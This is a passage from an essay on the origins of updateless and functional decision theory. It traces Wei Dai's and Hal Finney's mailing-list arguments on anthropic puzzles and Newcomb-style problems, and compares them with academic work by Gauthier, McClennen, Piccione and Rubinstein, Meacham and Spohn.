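The smoking row deserves the least weight. AlephNeil argues that UDT smokes because a lesion that makes people choose to smoke has in effect written part of their source code in advance, and UDT ignores any such interference. One commenter thought this looked like cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent also smokes, but they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem because it requires an agent that does not know its own desires. They prefer the XOR blackmail as an objection to EDT, since an EDT agent pays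 there even with perfect self-knowledge.

The table also does not show that FDT agents do best in every problem. They would do worse than CDT agents if a mind reader gave a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the dilemma at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness, and they show why one is hard to find with an example in which someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win.

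The largest gap in FDT is that it doesn't say how to construct the graphs it relies on. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that a full statement of the theory would have to specify how probable each outcome would be if FDT recommended a given act, even if it actually recommends another. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for logical dependence and are unsure whether Pearl's framework could accommodate one. They drew the graphs behind their verdicts themselves, separately for each dilemma.

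## How the ideas were reached, according to the posts and their authors

Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017, but most of its ideas are older. The people who developed them worked mainly through mailing lists and forum posts, which are dated and preserve mistakes that a finished paper would leave out. Wei Dai, the programmer who proposed UDT, left the longest record. He started out in cryptography and published one of the first descriptions of a cryptocurrency in 1998. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai (2025) recalls becoming interested in decision theory for a very different reason than Yudkowsky. He was trying to solve anthropic reasoning, which deals with probabilities when one's own existence, copies or location is part of the evidence.

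### Coins, clones and Sleeping Beauty

The best-known anthropic puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and erase her memory of the first waking in between. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. Others answer 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

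Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the first formal analysis of the problem to 1997. In September of that year, Dai posted a similar puzzle to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Finney (1997), in *Re: copying related probability question*, quotes one version, in which a subject takes a sleeping pill. While he sleeps, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and, if it lands heads, makes an exact duplicate of him. When he wakes, the experimenter explains this and tells him that he is not the duplicate. The question is how probable it is that the coin landed heads.

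One can get 1/3 by supposing that, before learning whether he is the clone, the subject gives heads a probability of 1/2 and divides it equally between being the original and being the clone. Learning that he isn't the clone leaves 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so the probability of heads becomes 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. Dai thought the answer was 1/2, since the possible rearrangement of some matter that the subject cannot observe should not affect his view of the coin. According to Finney's reply the next day, Dai also argued from a bet. Someone who gives heads a probability of a should accept losing 1/a dollars on heads and winning 1/(1 − a) dollars on tails, because he expects to break even. With a = 1/3, he loses $3 on heads and wins $1.50 on tails. Since the coin is fair, the experimenter makes an average profit of 75 cents. Finney answered that where cloning is involved, one could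 argue for counting the outcome of a bet separately for each instance of the person. He attributed the answer 1/3 to "Eliezer", evidently Yudkowsky.

In 1997 these people were already arguing about a probability by asking what someone would lose by acting on it. They had no new theory of choice, and for a while Dai looked for a better theory of probability instead. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he launched another mailing list, everything-list, in January 1998. Its members discussed the hypothesis that all possible universes exist.

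That hypothesis seems to imply that you are probably the product of a trivial program that counts upwards, since such a program will eventually write out every possible pattern, including one that matches your mind exactly. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, restates the solution that Dai proposed that January. It measures how much a program contributes to a mind by adding the information needed to create the program's output to the information needed to locate the mind in that output. The counting program is very short, but its output contains so much else that an instruction for finding the mind would be enormous, so the program contributes very little. Similarly, some subset of the molecular collisions in a vat of water matches the firing of your neurons, but picking out that subset would take something like a full neural simulation.

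Dai's proposal later became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution + absolute self-selection assumption". The wiki page *UDASSA* explains the two halves. The first is to encode a snapshot of a mind as a string of bits and weight the string by the programs that produce it, where each extra bit in a program halves its contribution. The second is to treat that weight as the probability of being in that state of mind.

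The answer this gives for Sleeping Beauty depends on the coding. If programs of equal length produce each of the three possible wakings, heads gets probability 1/3. If a program spends one bit on heads or tails, and a second bit on Monday or Tuesday only after tails, heads gets 1/2. Finney had noticed the general difficulty in 1999, when he wrote that one could plausibly penalize programs for their size, their running time or the length of their output. In the same thread, Dai wrote that the premise of being a random sample can only explain who one is, and can't support new conclusions, because one's knowledge of who one actually is supersedes it.

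In February 2001 he proposed to do without such probabilities. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, starts from the problem of the reference class. Anyone who treats herself as a random sample must say what she is a sample of, for example all humans or all conscious beings, and her answer affects the probabilities. Most proposals leave out beings that are not conscious, so Dai imagined a non-sentient "oracle", a machine built to pursue some goal by answering questions:

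1. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance of itself that is about to answer the question in hand.
2. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen across all the worlds if all of those instances gave it.
3. It gives the answer with the best consequences by the standard of its goal.

Dai wrote that a person facing a bet on a coin could do the same and would never need to ask how probable it was that the coin had landed heads.

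Sleeping Beauty shows how this works. Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys whenever she wakes, she loses c after heads and gains 2 × (1 − c) after tails. Her average gain is

½ × (−c) + ½ × 2 × (1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c

so she should pay anything up to 67 cents, as someone would who gave heads a probability of 1/3. Now suppose that the seller honours only one ticket per experiment. Her average gain becomes ½ × (−c) + ½ × (1 − c) = ½ − c, and she should pay at most 50 cents, as if heads had a probability of 1/2. She knows exactly as much about the coin in both cases. What differs is how often her decision counts, which was Finney's point in 1997.

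The physicist Jacques Mallah objected that one still needs to know the weight of each kind of experience, which plays the role of a probability. He also pointed out that people use anthropic reasoning to find something out and decision theory to achieve something. Dai replied that an agent can care about any property of the whole structure of computation, so its values can supply the weights. On wanting to find things out, he wrote, "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." Someone who simply wants to know whether the coin landed heads can't find out from the oracle's procedure, and Dai had to hold that nothing was missing.

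The procedure is a clear precursor to UDT1. The oracle evaluates each answer across all worlds, without narrowing them down to the one it is in. But it considers only its own instances, so Dai did not yet have a way to include a predictor that works out the oracle's answer without running the oracle.

### Two copies and a retraction

The members of everything-list were outsiders, but they read professional work. In *decision theory papers*, Dai (2002) asked who else was interested in decision theory as it relates to the all-universes hypothesis, and recommended a paper by the economist Barton Lipman on agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. That July, in *Re: being inside a universe*, Finney (2002) wrote that he was a hundred pages into James Joyce's *Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, which Dai had recommended. He said the subject had seemed trivial to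 him until then, because one just picks the best outcome.

A discussion on the list came close to a central idea of TDT that same month. In June Dai had announced the incorrectness of the self-sampling assumption, on which one reasons as if one were a random member of a reference class. He retracted the claim less than two weeks later, and explains why with two examples in *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002).

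In one thought experiment, two copies of a person, A and B, must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. A's choice wins the person a good television (option 1) or a worse one (option 2). B's choice wins a stereo (option 1) or a good television (option 2). The person likes either television better than the stereo, but would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions. A copy that thinks "I am A or B with equal probability" and values each prize separately prefers option 2, so the person ends up with two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested that a copy should consider itself to be both A and B, which leads it to choose option 1 and wins the person the better pair of prizes.

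Dai changed his mind because of the other example, which he called the amnesiac prisoner's dilemma. In it, each player gets one year in prison if both cooperate and five if both defect. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. Neither player remembers which of the two he is. If each considers himself to be both players, he cooperates. Dai thought that this "contradicts our intuition", so he dropped the suggestion and treated the copies as separate players in a game. If you expect the other player to cooperate, you do better by defecting whichever player you are, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

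Finney (2002) objected two days later in *Re: SSA and game theory*. Suppose that both players are deterministic computations, and that whoever duplicated them also duplicated the state of their random number generators. Then they physically cannot choose differently from each other, and the other player is no freer than an image in a mirror. The game has two possible outcomes instead of four, and mutual cooperation is the better one.

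Finney then applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. In his version, the experimenter runs the subject's computation until it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes accordingly and runs it again. The subject knows that it will be in this state twice and cannot tell which run it is in. On the first run, its decision causally determines how the boxes are filled. Finney suggested that the 50% chance of being in the first run might justify taking one box even on a causal analysis. A 50% chance of causing a $1,000,000 gain is worth far more than $1,000, provided the subject on the first run cares what happens on the second.

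These two messages contain much of the case for treating a decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places. According to Rice's timeline, Dai later described Finney's ideas as "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". He did not find them persuasive in 2002. He and Finney may have been thinking of different cases, because Dai was mainly worried about players who want different things, while Finney stipulated that both players were running exactly the same program.

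### From five steps to UDT1.1

Dai kept trying to build a general theory. In August 2002 he posted a framework for decisions across many universes. It extended Joyce's theory to agents who are not logically omniscient and don't know which universe they are in. A simpler version followed four years later. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, asks whether there is a difference between physical and mathematical existence, and approaches the question by describing how an ideally rational agent would decide:

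1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to "me", meaning my present moment of experience.
2. Identify the mathematical structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those I care about.
4. For each option, deduce its consequences in each of the structures I care about.
5. Take the option whose consequences I prefer overall.

Dai saw no step at which a distinction between physical and mathematical existence would matter. An agent that decided to care only about physically existing structures would have no way of telling which ones they were.

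Another member, Brent Meeker, suspected a hidden dualism in which the agent is a mathematical structure and also stands outside it making decisions. Dai guessed that the underlying worry was that an agent that is a structure should be able to deduce its decision without going through the steps. He answered that no such deduction is possible, because if a method let agents predict their own decisions, someone could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite. So an agent can learn its decision only by making it. This helps to explain how a deterministic program can seriously consider several options, which all of the later theories need.

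Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT". It differs from UDT1 mainly in the first step, which treated "me" as a single thing that included the agent's memories and current experience. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Dai separated the decision algorithm S from its input X. This made it possible to ask what S would return on an input it had not received, a question UDT1.1 depends on.

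In May 2006 MIT Press published Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, a book on paradoxes from physics to ethics. In Rice's timeline, the productive period begins that year. In September 2007 Dai explained in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* why he was giving up his 1999 position. He again used a bet to test a rule about probability. The post opens with a prisoner in a computer simulation who bets on the throw of a ten-sided die, with the winnings going to his wife and children. LessWrong opened in February 2009, and on 19 March one of its members, Vladimir Nesov, posted counterfactual mugging, the problem in which Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed.

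Dai said he wrote his August post, which combined ideas from the forum with some of his own, because there seemed to be little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. The post drew 142 comments. On 20 August, in a comment on a LessWrong post about the ingredients of TDT, Drescher proposed his own theory, which he called metacircular decision theory. In February 2010 Dai published the case of the two labelled copies that both answer A, and the fix that turned UDT1 into UDT1.1. Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT also appeared that year.

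### The reasoning moves

These writers repeatedly asked what program one would write instead of what a person should do. Dai used a question-answering machine in 2001, described an ideal for an AI in 2006, and wrote in his 2009 post, "Put yourself in the place of an AI". Finney's 2002 argument for cooperation works because he replaced people with deterministic computations. This substitution helps because a program can have many instances, its inputs are explicit, and nobody needs to settle whether it is conscious or has free will before asking what it should return.

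Asking about programs also favours one side. A programmer chooses before the program has observed anything, so she has nothing to update on, and from her position the best program is the one with the best average results over everything that might happen. The question therefore comes close to assuming that a theory of choice should evaluate policies, which two-boxers dispute.

The group also wanted a single answer to many puzzles. In June 2012 Dai published a list of problems that had motivated UDT, and in 2025 he said that in 2009 he had been looking for a simple formulation that would solve all the problems known at the time. This demand makes ad hoc solutions harder, because a rule adjusted to fit one case will often fail another. But meeting it is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the people who proposed the theory also chose the problems. One reader questioned why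 the 2012 list included quantum immortality, the idea that a person will always find herself surviving if every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. The reader thought that CDT and EDT could handle it equally well once people had settled their values. Dai replied that before UDT he had not understood what a decision was in such a universe. He had considered the idea that our decisions don't change the universe as a whole and only choose the branch in which our consciousness continues.

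Dai was also willing to give up updating, which everyone had treated as fixed. He thinks Yudkowsky, who was also interested in anthropic reasoning, missed this step by not making what Dai calls "the radical call" that the problem might be unsolvable as posed and that a change in decision theory could sidestep it. Dai worked out some of the drawbacks of giving up updating only afterwards. In November 2009, three months after the UDT post, he discussed a paper by Paolo Ghirardato that gives axioms for preferences under which an agent maximizes expected utility and does Bayesian updating. He pointed out that counterfactual mugging violates one of the axioms, as does the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about an agent who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit. Anyone who finds that axiom compelling can therefore treat it as a reason to reject updateless choice.

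The most familiar of these moves is to test a theory against a counterexample and repair as little as possible. Dai's 2010 repair is a clear example. UDT1 had failed by its own standard, and he changed what the agent chooses while keeping the rest of the theory. He had made the same move in July 2002, when he found that his suggestion led to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, treated this as a counterexample, and changed the theory so that its agents would defect. By 2009 he regarded cooperation with a copy as correct, though a two-boxer might say he was right in 2002. A counterexample counts against a theory only if one trusts the verdict that the theory violates, and in 2002 Dai trusted a verdict that he later gave up.

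Finally, they required reflective consistency. An agent that updates fails this requirement in Nesov's problem, counterfactual mugging, because it wants to be an agent that pays before the toss but not after seeing heads. Dai had stopped updating in the anthropic puzzles to avoid a question that seemed to have no good answer. In counterfactual mugging, not updating changes what the agent does and earns it more on average. Dai recalls that he looked for a better formulation partly because he noticed that his old idea seemed to fit Nesov's problem.

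### How Dai explains it

In his 2025 post, Dai tries to work out why he succeeded, hoping to reproduce his abilities in others. He describes his intelligence as high but not world-class, and says that most of what he achieved came from choosing promising problems that others ignored. At first this looks to him like unusually good intuition, which puzzles him because experts usually acquire intuition through long experience and he was often a newcomer. He then suggests, without ruling out luck, that it may have been ordinary good judgment without two common distortions, overconfidence and institutional pressure. He learned to attack his own proposals first from cryptography, where people often can't prove that a design is secure, and flaws are subtle but hard to deny once someone points them out. As for institutional pressure, he had a bad early experience with peer review, and he earned enough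 from software to retire in his late twenties and think about whatever he liked.

The old messages confirm a good part of his story. He was working on anthropic puzzles from 1997 and proposed to sidestep them in 2001. He recalls that his early theory would have cooperated with a twin, and that he added complications to make it defect, "not questioning the conventional wisdom". In a message of July 2002 he makes that kind of change. The messages also show his habit of self-criticism. He withdrew his claim about the self-sampling assumption within two weeks, and later argued at length against his own 1999 proposal.

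Other parts fit less well. Dai writes that he got the hint that cooperation can be rational from Yudkowsky, but Finney had argued for it in a direct reply to him seven years earlier. Dai's recollection could still be accurate, since people can hear an argument more than once before it has an effect, but the delay suggests that he needed something besides the argument. He was independent of institutions but still accepted the conventional view of the prisoner's dilemma, and self-scepticism may have led him to distrust his own better suggestion. He also writes that he was "intellectually almost completely alone" for many years, naming Finney among a few exceptions, but he had more company than that on the list. When he posted the oracle in 2001, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber replied that it reminded him of recent work by Marcus Hutter on a universal theory of AI, and Mallah argued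 with Dai in detail.

One reader of the 2025 post thought that people who change fields often bring ideas that the specialists lack, which fits a cryptographer who looked to decision theory for help with probability. Another doubted that this style of thinking could achieve much more. He saw UDT as a point where philosophizing stops being productive and one should return to the details of the world, as people did when probability theory grew out of games of chance.

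Dai's testimony is also subject to selection bias. He set out to explain a success, and he judges it partly by whether others later took up his ideas. A fair test would compare his habits with those of self-critical, independent people who worked on the same questions and got nowhere, but such people rarely write about it. Even his own record contains many more attempts than results. His publication list includes nearly forty discussions he started on everything-list between 1998 and 2007, with titles such as "another paradox and a solution" and "a baysian solution". The four or five that lead to UDT are easy to pick out in hindsight, and labels such as "proto-UDT" came later.

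In April 2011 the researcher Paul Christiano published a post on anthropic reasoning. He learned from Dai's comment that his approach closely resembled UDASSA, and added a note that the two were exactly the same. Dai told him that UDASSA had been his own main approach until he gave it up for UDT. Christiano had independently reached a theory that Dai had already rejected, so independent discovery is weak evidence that an idea is right, at least among people who start from similar assumptions about computation and probability.

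The public messages are also incomplete. Yudkowsky had developed TDT before he published it, so its origins are harder to date than those of UDT. From 2010, some of the discussion took place on a private mailing list, the decision theory workshop. Drescher posed a new problem there in April 2010 that became public only in May 2011, and Dai proposed a further version of UDT there in 2011 that outsiders could first read about in 2013. Other ideas may have gone almost unrecorded. In a May 2007 blog post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described his conversations with Joshua Von Korff, who had apparently devised a decision procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case. The post does not make clear when Von Korff thought of it or whether he ever wrote it up.

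## Similar ideas in academic philosophy and economics

UDT and FDT combine two separable ideas. The first is that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The second is that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a computation that also determines what its copies and good predictors do. Philosophers and economists had published versions of both ideas, some of them about twenty years before Dai's 2009 post. How much UDT and FDT added depends on how similar those earlier versions were.

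### Cooperation among similar agents

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used "superrationality" to mean a way of reasoning about games that look the same to every player. *Timeline of decision theory* dates it to his 1985 book *Metamagical Themas*. A superrational player assumes that the game has one rational answer and that all the players are rational enough to find it. The player therefore expects everyone to choose alike, and makes the choice that is best if everyone makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to cooperate.

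Finney's 2002 argument to Dai has the same form, since it also rules out outcomes in which the players choose differently. But Hofstadter relied on a claim about rational people in general, which a sceptic can deny, while Finney assumed only that the players were two runs of one program. Superrationality also does not obviously extend to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor does not face the same choice as the agent, and it has no counterpart to UDT's updatelessness.

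The philosopher David Gauthier defended cooperation differently in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. He also argued that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier called people with this disposition constrained maximizers and contrasted them with straightforward maximizers, who try to maximize their utility at each choice.

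A small example shows what the argument needs. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 3, and cooperating with a defector 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, he wrongly cooperates with probability q. Otherwise both players defect. The average payoffs are:

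- Constrained: ½ × (1 + p) + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 + (p − q)/2
- Straightforward: ½ × (1 + 2q) + ½ × 1 = 1 + q

The constrained maximizers do better if p is more than three times q, so the argument works only if people can judge one another's dispositions fairly well. It also takes the make-up of the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may hold only for a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers.

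Gauthier's theory, like FDT, allows a disposition's results to justify an act that leaves the agent worse off at the time. But it does not use logical dependence. His agents cooperate because each can see what the other is like, which is an ordinary causal process. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that he never specified the mechanism by which agents would come to constrain themselves. This objection is weaker against the LessWrong theories because a programmer can write the constraint into an AI, but it is just as strong if those theories are meant to guide people.

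### Plans and the absent-minded driver

Edward McClennen moved the discussion from dispositions to plans. He also wrote about Gauthier's thesis in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he defended resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out because it adopted it, even if by then it would otherwise prefer something else. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and considers only the plans it expects to follow. In Parfit's desert, the driver leaves the sophisticated agent behind, while the resolute agent gets the lift and pays.

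A resolute agent needs an earlier plan. It pays in counterfactual mugging if it heard Omega's rules before the coin toss and decided then to pay. But in the usual telling, Omega explains the rules only after the coin has landed, so the agent has no plan to keep. A UDT agent pays in both versions. Bermúdez (2010) raises a difficulty that also affects UDT: resolute choice seems compelling from the agent's perspective before it sets out, but the agent has to act later, from a different perspective.

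Economists came closest to UDT in a problem about a forgetful driver. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

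If he cannot randomize, his best plan is to drive on at every intersection, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan.

Randomizing does not remove the conflict. Let p be the probability that he continues at each intersection. From the bar, his expected payoff is

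p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With that plan he reaches the second intersection two thirds as often as the first, so on finding himself at an intersection he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, he maximizes

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

and the best p is 1/3. A driver who followed this revised rule at both intersections would average only 1. He has learned nothing at the intersection that he did not expect at the bar, and his preferences haven't changed.

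Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between two principles. One is that an agent with an optimal plan need not reconsider it unless its information or preferences change. The other is that an agent should always maximize its expected payoff given its present beliefs. They also explored a way to reconcile the two, described by Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in which the driver may reconsider what to do at this intersection but not what he will do at any later one. If p stays at 2/3 elsewhere, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but that there is no paradox.

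Dai discussed the problem a month after proposing UDT, in a September 2009 post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. A UDT1 agent keeps the plan made at the bar, because it chooses the outputs with the highest average payoff over the whole trip. Dai asked why Aumann and his colleagues had defended a more complicated rule, under which several choices can be acceptable when only one is the best plan, and none is acceptable if the driver can't randomize. He guessed that the simple answer might have seemed too obvious to publish or too alien for human beings, and that the economists were considering one case of inconsistency without the others in mind. He also conceded that UDT doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection, which he found unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

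The economists were therefore studying a single choice that takes effect in two places, and they knew that it is best to evaluate it from the start. Piccione and Rubinstein also credit a 1957 paper by Isbell with an interpretation that comes even closer to updateless decision theory, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organization of many agents with the same interests and its strategy is the set of instructions they receive. Commentators on UDT1.1 later described the versions of an agent in different situations in almost the same way. But the driver's problem contains no predictor, and the economists did not develop the idea of evaluating a choice from the start into a general theory of choice.

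### Binding and Meacham's cohesive rule

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published a more extreme example in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. One more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others. A CDT or EDT agent that regards its choices as independent therefore takes them all, gaining 1 from the apple and losing 10 from the expulsion.

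Arntzenius and his coauthors argued that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, meaning to commit irrevocably to a course of action, and not from the decision theories. If binding were one of her options, both theories would permit her to bind herself to stop after, say, a hundred pieces. A passage quoted in the *Timeline* lists the three among those who applied Gauthier's idea of choosing a global policy. This overstates the resemblance, because they agreed that the policy would be better but denied that an agent that cannot bind itself is irrational for not following it.

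Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects that defence. A problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem with more options, so doing well there does not excuse doing badly here. The excuse would work if no decision rule could save an agent that can't bind itself, and Meacham shows that one can. His "cohesive decision theory" tells the agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the outset. A comprehensive strategy, CS, assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and its available acts. The value of a strategy is

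CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder. With EDT's conditional probabilities in its place, the rule is evidential, and with CDT's causal ones it is causal. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the present problem.

In counterfactual mugging, only two kinds of strategy matter, those on which the agent pays after seeing heads and those on which it refuses. If Omega never errs, the evidential version gives:

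- Pay: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- Refuse: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

The agent has seen heads and its current credence in tails is zero, but it uses that credence only to find the relevant entry in its strategy, which is "pay". The figures are the same as in Dai's calculation, except that his AI starts with $100. Like UDT1.1, the rule chooses a whole policy using probabilities from before any observation.

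The causal version can give the opposite answer. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the agent's strategy could affect it, and let r be the probability that Omega predicted payment. Paying is then worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000r, so the agent refuses. Meacham makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent that can bind itself will take both boxes in that case.

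A long footnote in Meacham's paper already contains much of the later debate about UDT. He reports the complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, and replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory recommends. He points out that his agents still learn, because the strategy takes their current credences as input. Dai's urn example shows the same thing. He also considers whose initial credences to use, since a person's first beliefs seem arbitrary, and prefers the credences that someone ought to have with no evidence. Finally, he describes a "global" version, in which a strategy assigns acts to every possible agent at once. This would let Dai's two labelled copies coordinate, because they want the same thing. It would not make selfish players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each would rate highest the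 global strategy in which it defects and the other cooperates.

Meacham also had an idea similar to reflective consistency. In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms had asked when a decision rule would recommend itself as the rule to adopt. Meacham shows that EDT fails this test in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper had discussed, and that CDT fails it with Satan's apple. His own rule passes, but he acknowledges a drawback. It implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar she likes, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to give in once she is there.

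### Spohn's early decision

Meacham's rule doesn't include the idea of one computation running in several places. The nearest academic equivalent to that idea comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who was a committed two-boxer from 1976 but later changed his mind. His *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) argues that defenders of CDT should take one box.

He approaches Newcomb's problem through the toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours, and a brain scanner checks the intention. By noon the scanner has given its verdict, so drinking will bring you nothing, and if you know this at midnight it is hard to form the intention. Spohn answers that the usual causal diagram leaves out the decision. His argument, applied to the boxes, goes as follows:

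1. An act has a cause in the agent, the state of belief and desire that ends in a decision.
2. This state can have effects other than the act. A scanner can detect it, and so can a good predictor.
3. If the agent has in effect already decided when the predictor examines it, the decision causes both the prediction and the act.
4. A diagram that leaves out the decision must still record that common cause, and Spohn does so with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow does not stand for backward causation.
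5. Given this diagram, the agent maximizes expected utility by taking one box.

Spohn does not treat every correlation this way. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, he advises smoking. If the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would not have the desire and would not smoke.

Yudkowsky's TDT diagram has almost the same shape, with one node above both the prediction and the act. But Spohn's node is an event in the agent's mind, connected to the others by ordinary causal arrows, and it must come before the prediction. Spohn therefore has to say that someone who first hears of the boxes while standing in front of them was committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational. He admits that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty because his node is an abstract computation, which has no date, but he has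 to explain how something outside time can appear in a causal diagram. Spohn's paper has no rule like UDT's about observations. He writes "I don't know, and I think nobody knows" about the general rule for agents who make several decisions in sequence.

### The dispute over priority

LessWrong members argued from early on about their ignorance of this literature. About two years after UDT appeared, one member with a background in philosophy told another that it was blameworthy to work on a problem without finding out what others had done about it. The other admitted that reading papers was less fun than thinking about problems, and that it was fun to believe only a small community had the insight.

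Some years after FDT, Dai remarked that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered his ideas, and wondered how large their blind spots were. A reader answered that resolute choice dated from 1990 and had its own section in an introductory encyclopedia article, that Meacham's rule was in print, and that academics might ask the same question about LessWrong. Dai replied that these were only components, and that nobody in academia seemed to have combined updateless choice with logical dependence before MIRI's paper *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein. That paper cites both Meacham and Spohn. Dai thought he had come across their papers before and forgotten them, and he agreed that cohesive decision theory looked equivalent to an updateless form of EDT or CDT.

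The dates count against Dai's original remark. Meacham's draft of 20 May 2009 predates the UDT post by nearly three months and UDT1.1 by about nine. According to another participant in the exchange, the journal had received the article in 2008. Spohn first presented his argument at a conference in April 2003, nine months after Finney's messages to Dai and well before Yudkowsky published TDT. Dai's 2001 oracle, which chose without updating, predates both Meacham's draft and Spohn's talk, but he proposed it for anthropic puzzles and it did not choose policies. So at about the same time, academics independently found the half of UDT that concerns policies.

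Dai's narrower reply holds up better. Neither Meacham's rule nor Spohn's has both components. The smoking lesion and a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is made before the agent's birth show that the combination matters.

| Rule | Prediction before birth | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive, evidential version | One box | Abstains, unless it can observe its craving |
| Cohesive, causal version | Both boxes | Smokes |
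| Spohn's rule | Both boxes, as no decision could have caused the prediction | Smokes |
| FDT | One box | Smokes |

Only FDT, because it links computations, recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Dai's supporting evidence is weaker. He reasoned that Soares and Levinstein would have told him if they had found a theory like UDT, and that their reviewers would have objected to a new name for an old theory. But authors and reviewers often miss things, and Dai had forgotten two relevant papers himself. The link between computations that distinguishes FDT is also its least well-defined part, whereas Meacham's rule uses credences and strategies that any decision theorist would recognize.

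Independent discovery is evidence against the idea that updateless choice was merely a fashion among people interested in AI. Christiano shared most of Dai's assumptions about computation when he rediscovered UDASSA. But Meacham started from a puzzle about an infinitely divided apple and ordinary degrees of belief, with no programs or copies, and arrived at a rule under which the agent pays Omega. His work suggests that anyone who takes seriously the losses of agents who can't bind themselves will probably come across the idea of choosing policies.

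But the writers who found these rules did not necessarily accept them. Meacham introduced his rule as a counterexample to a claim about binding, noted that it has counterintuitive results, and allowed that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible. Piccione and Rubinstein regarded keeping to the original plan as one of two reasonable principles. Any parts of UDT that these writers had already worked out do not count as the LessWrong group's own contribution.

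## What has been proved

Around 2010, several people working on UDT began writing its problems as computer programs so that they could prove what an agent would do. Their agents can read their own source code or another player's, and choose by searching for proofs. Two academics later proved a different kind of result, which shows how to take money from agents that follow CDT.

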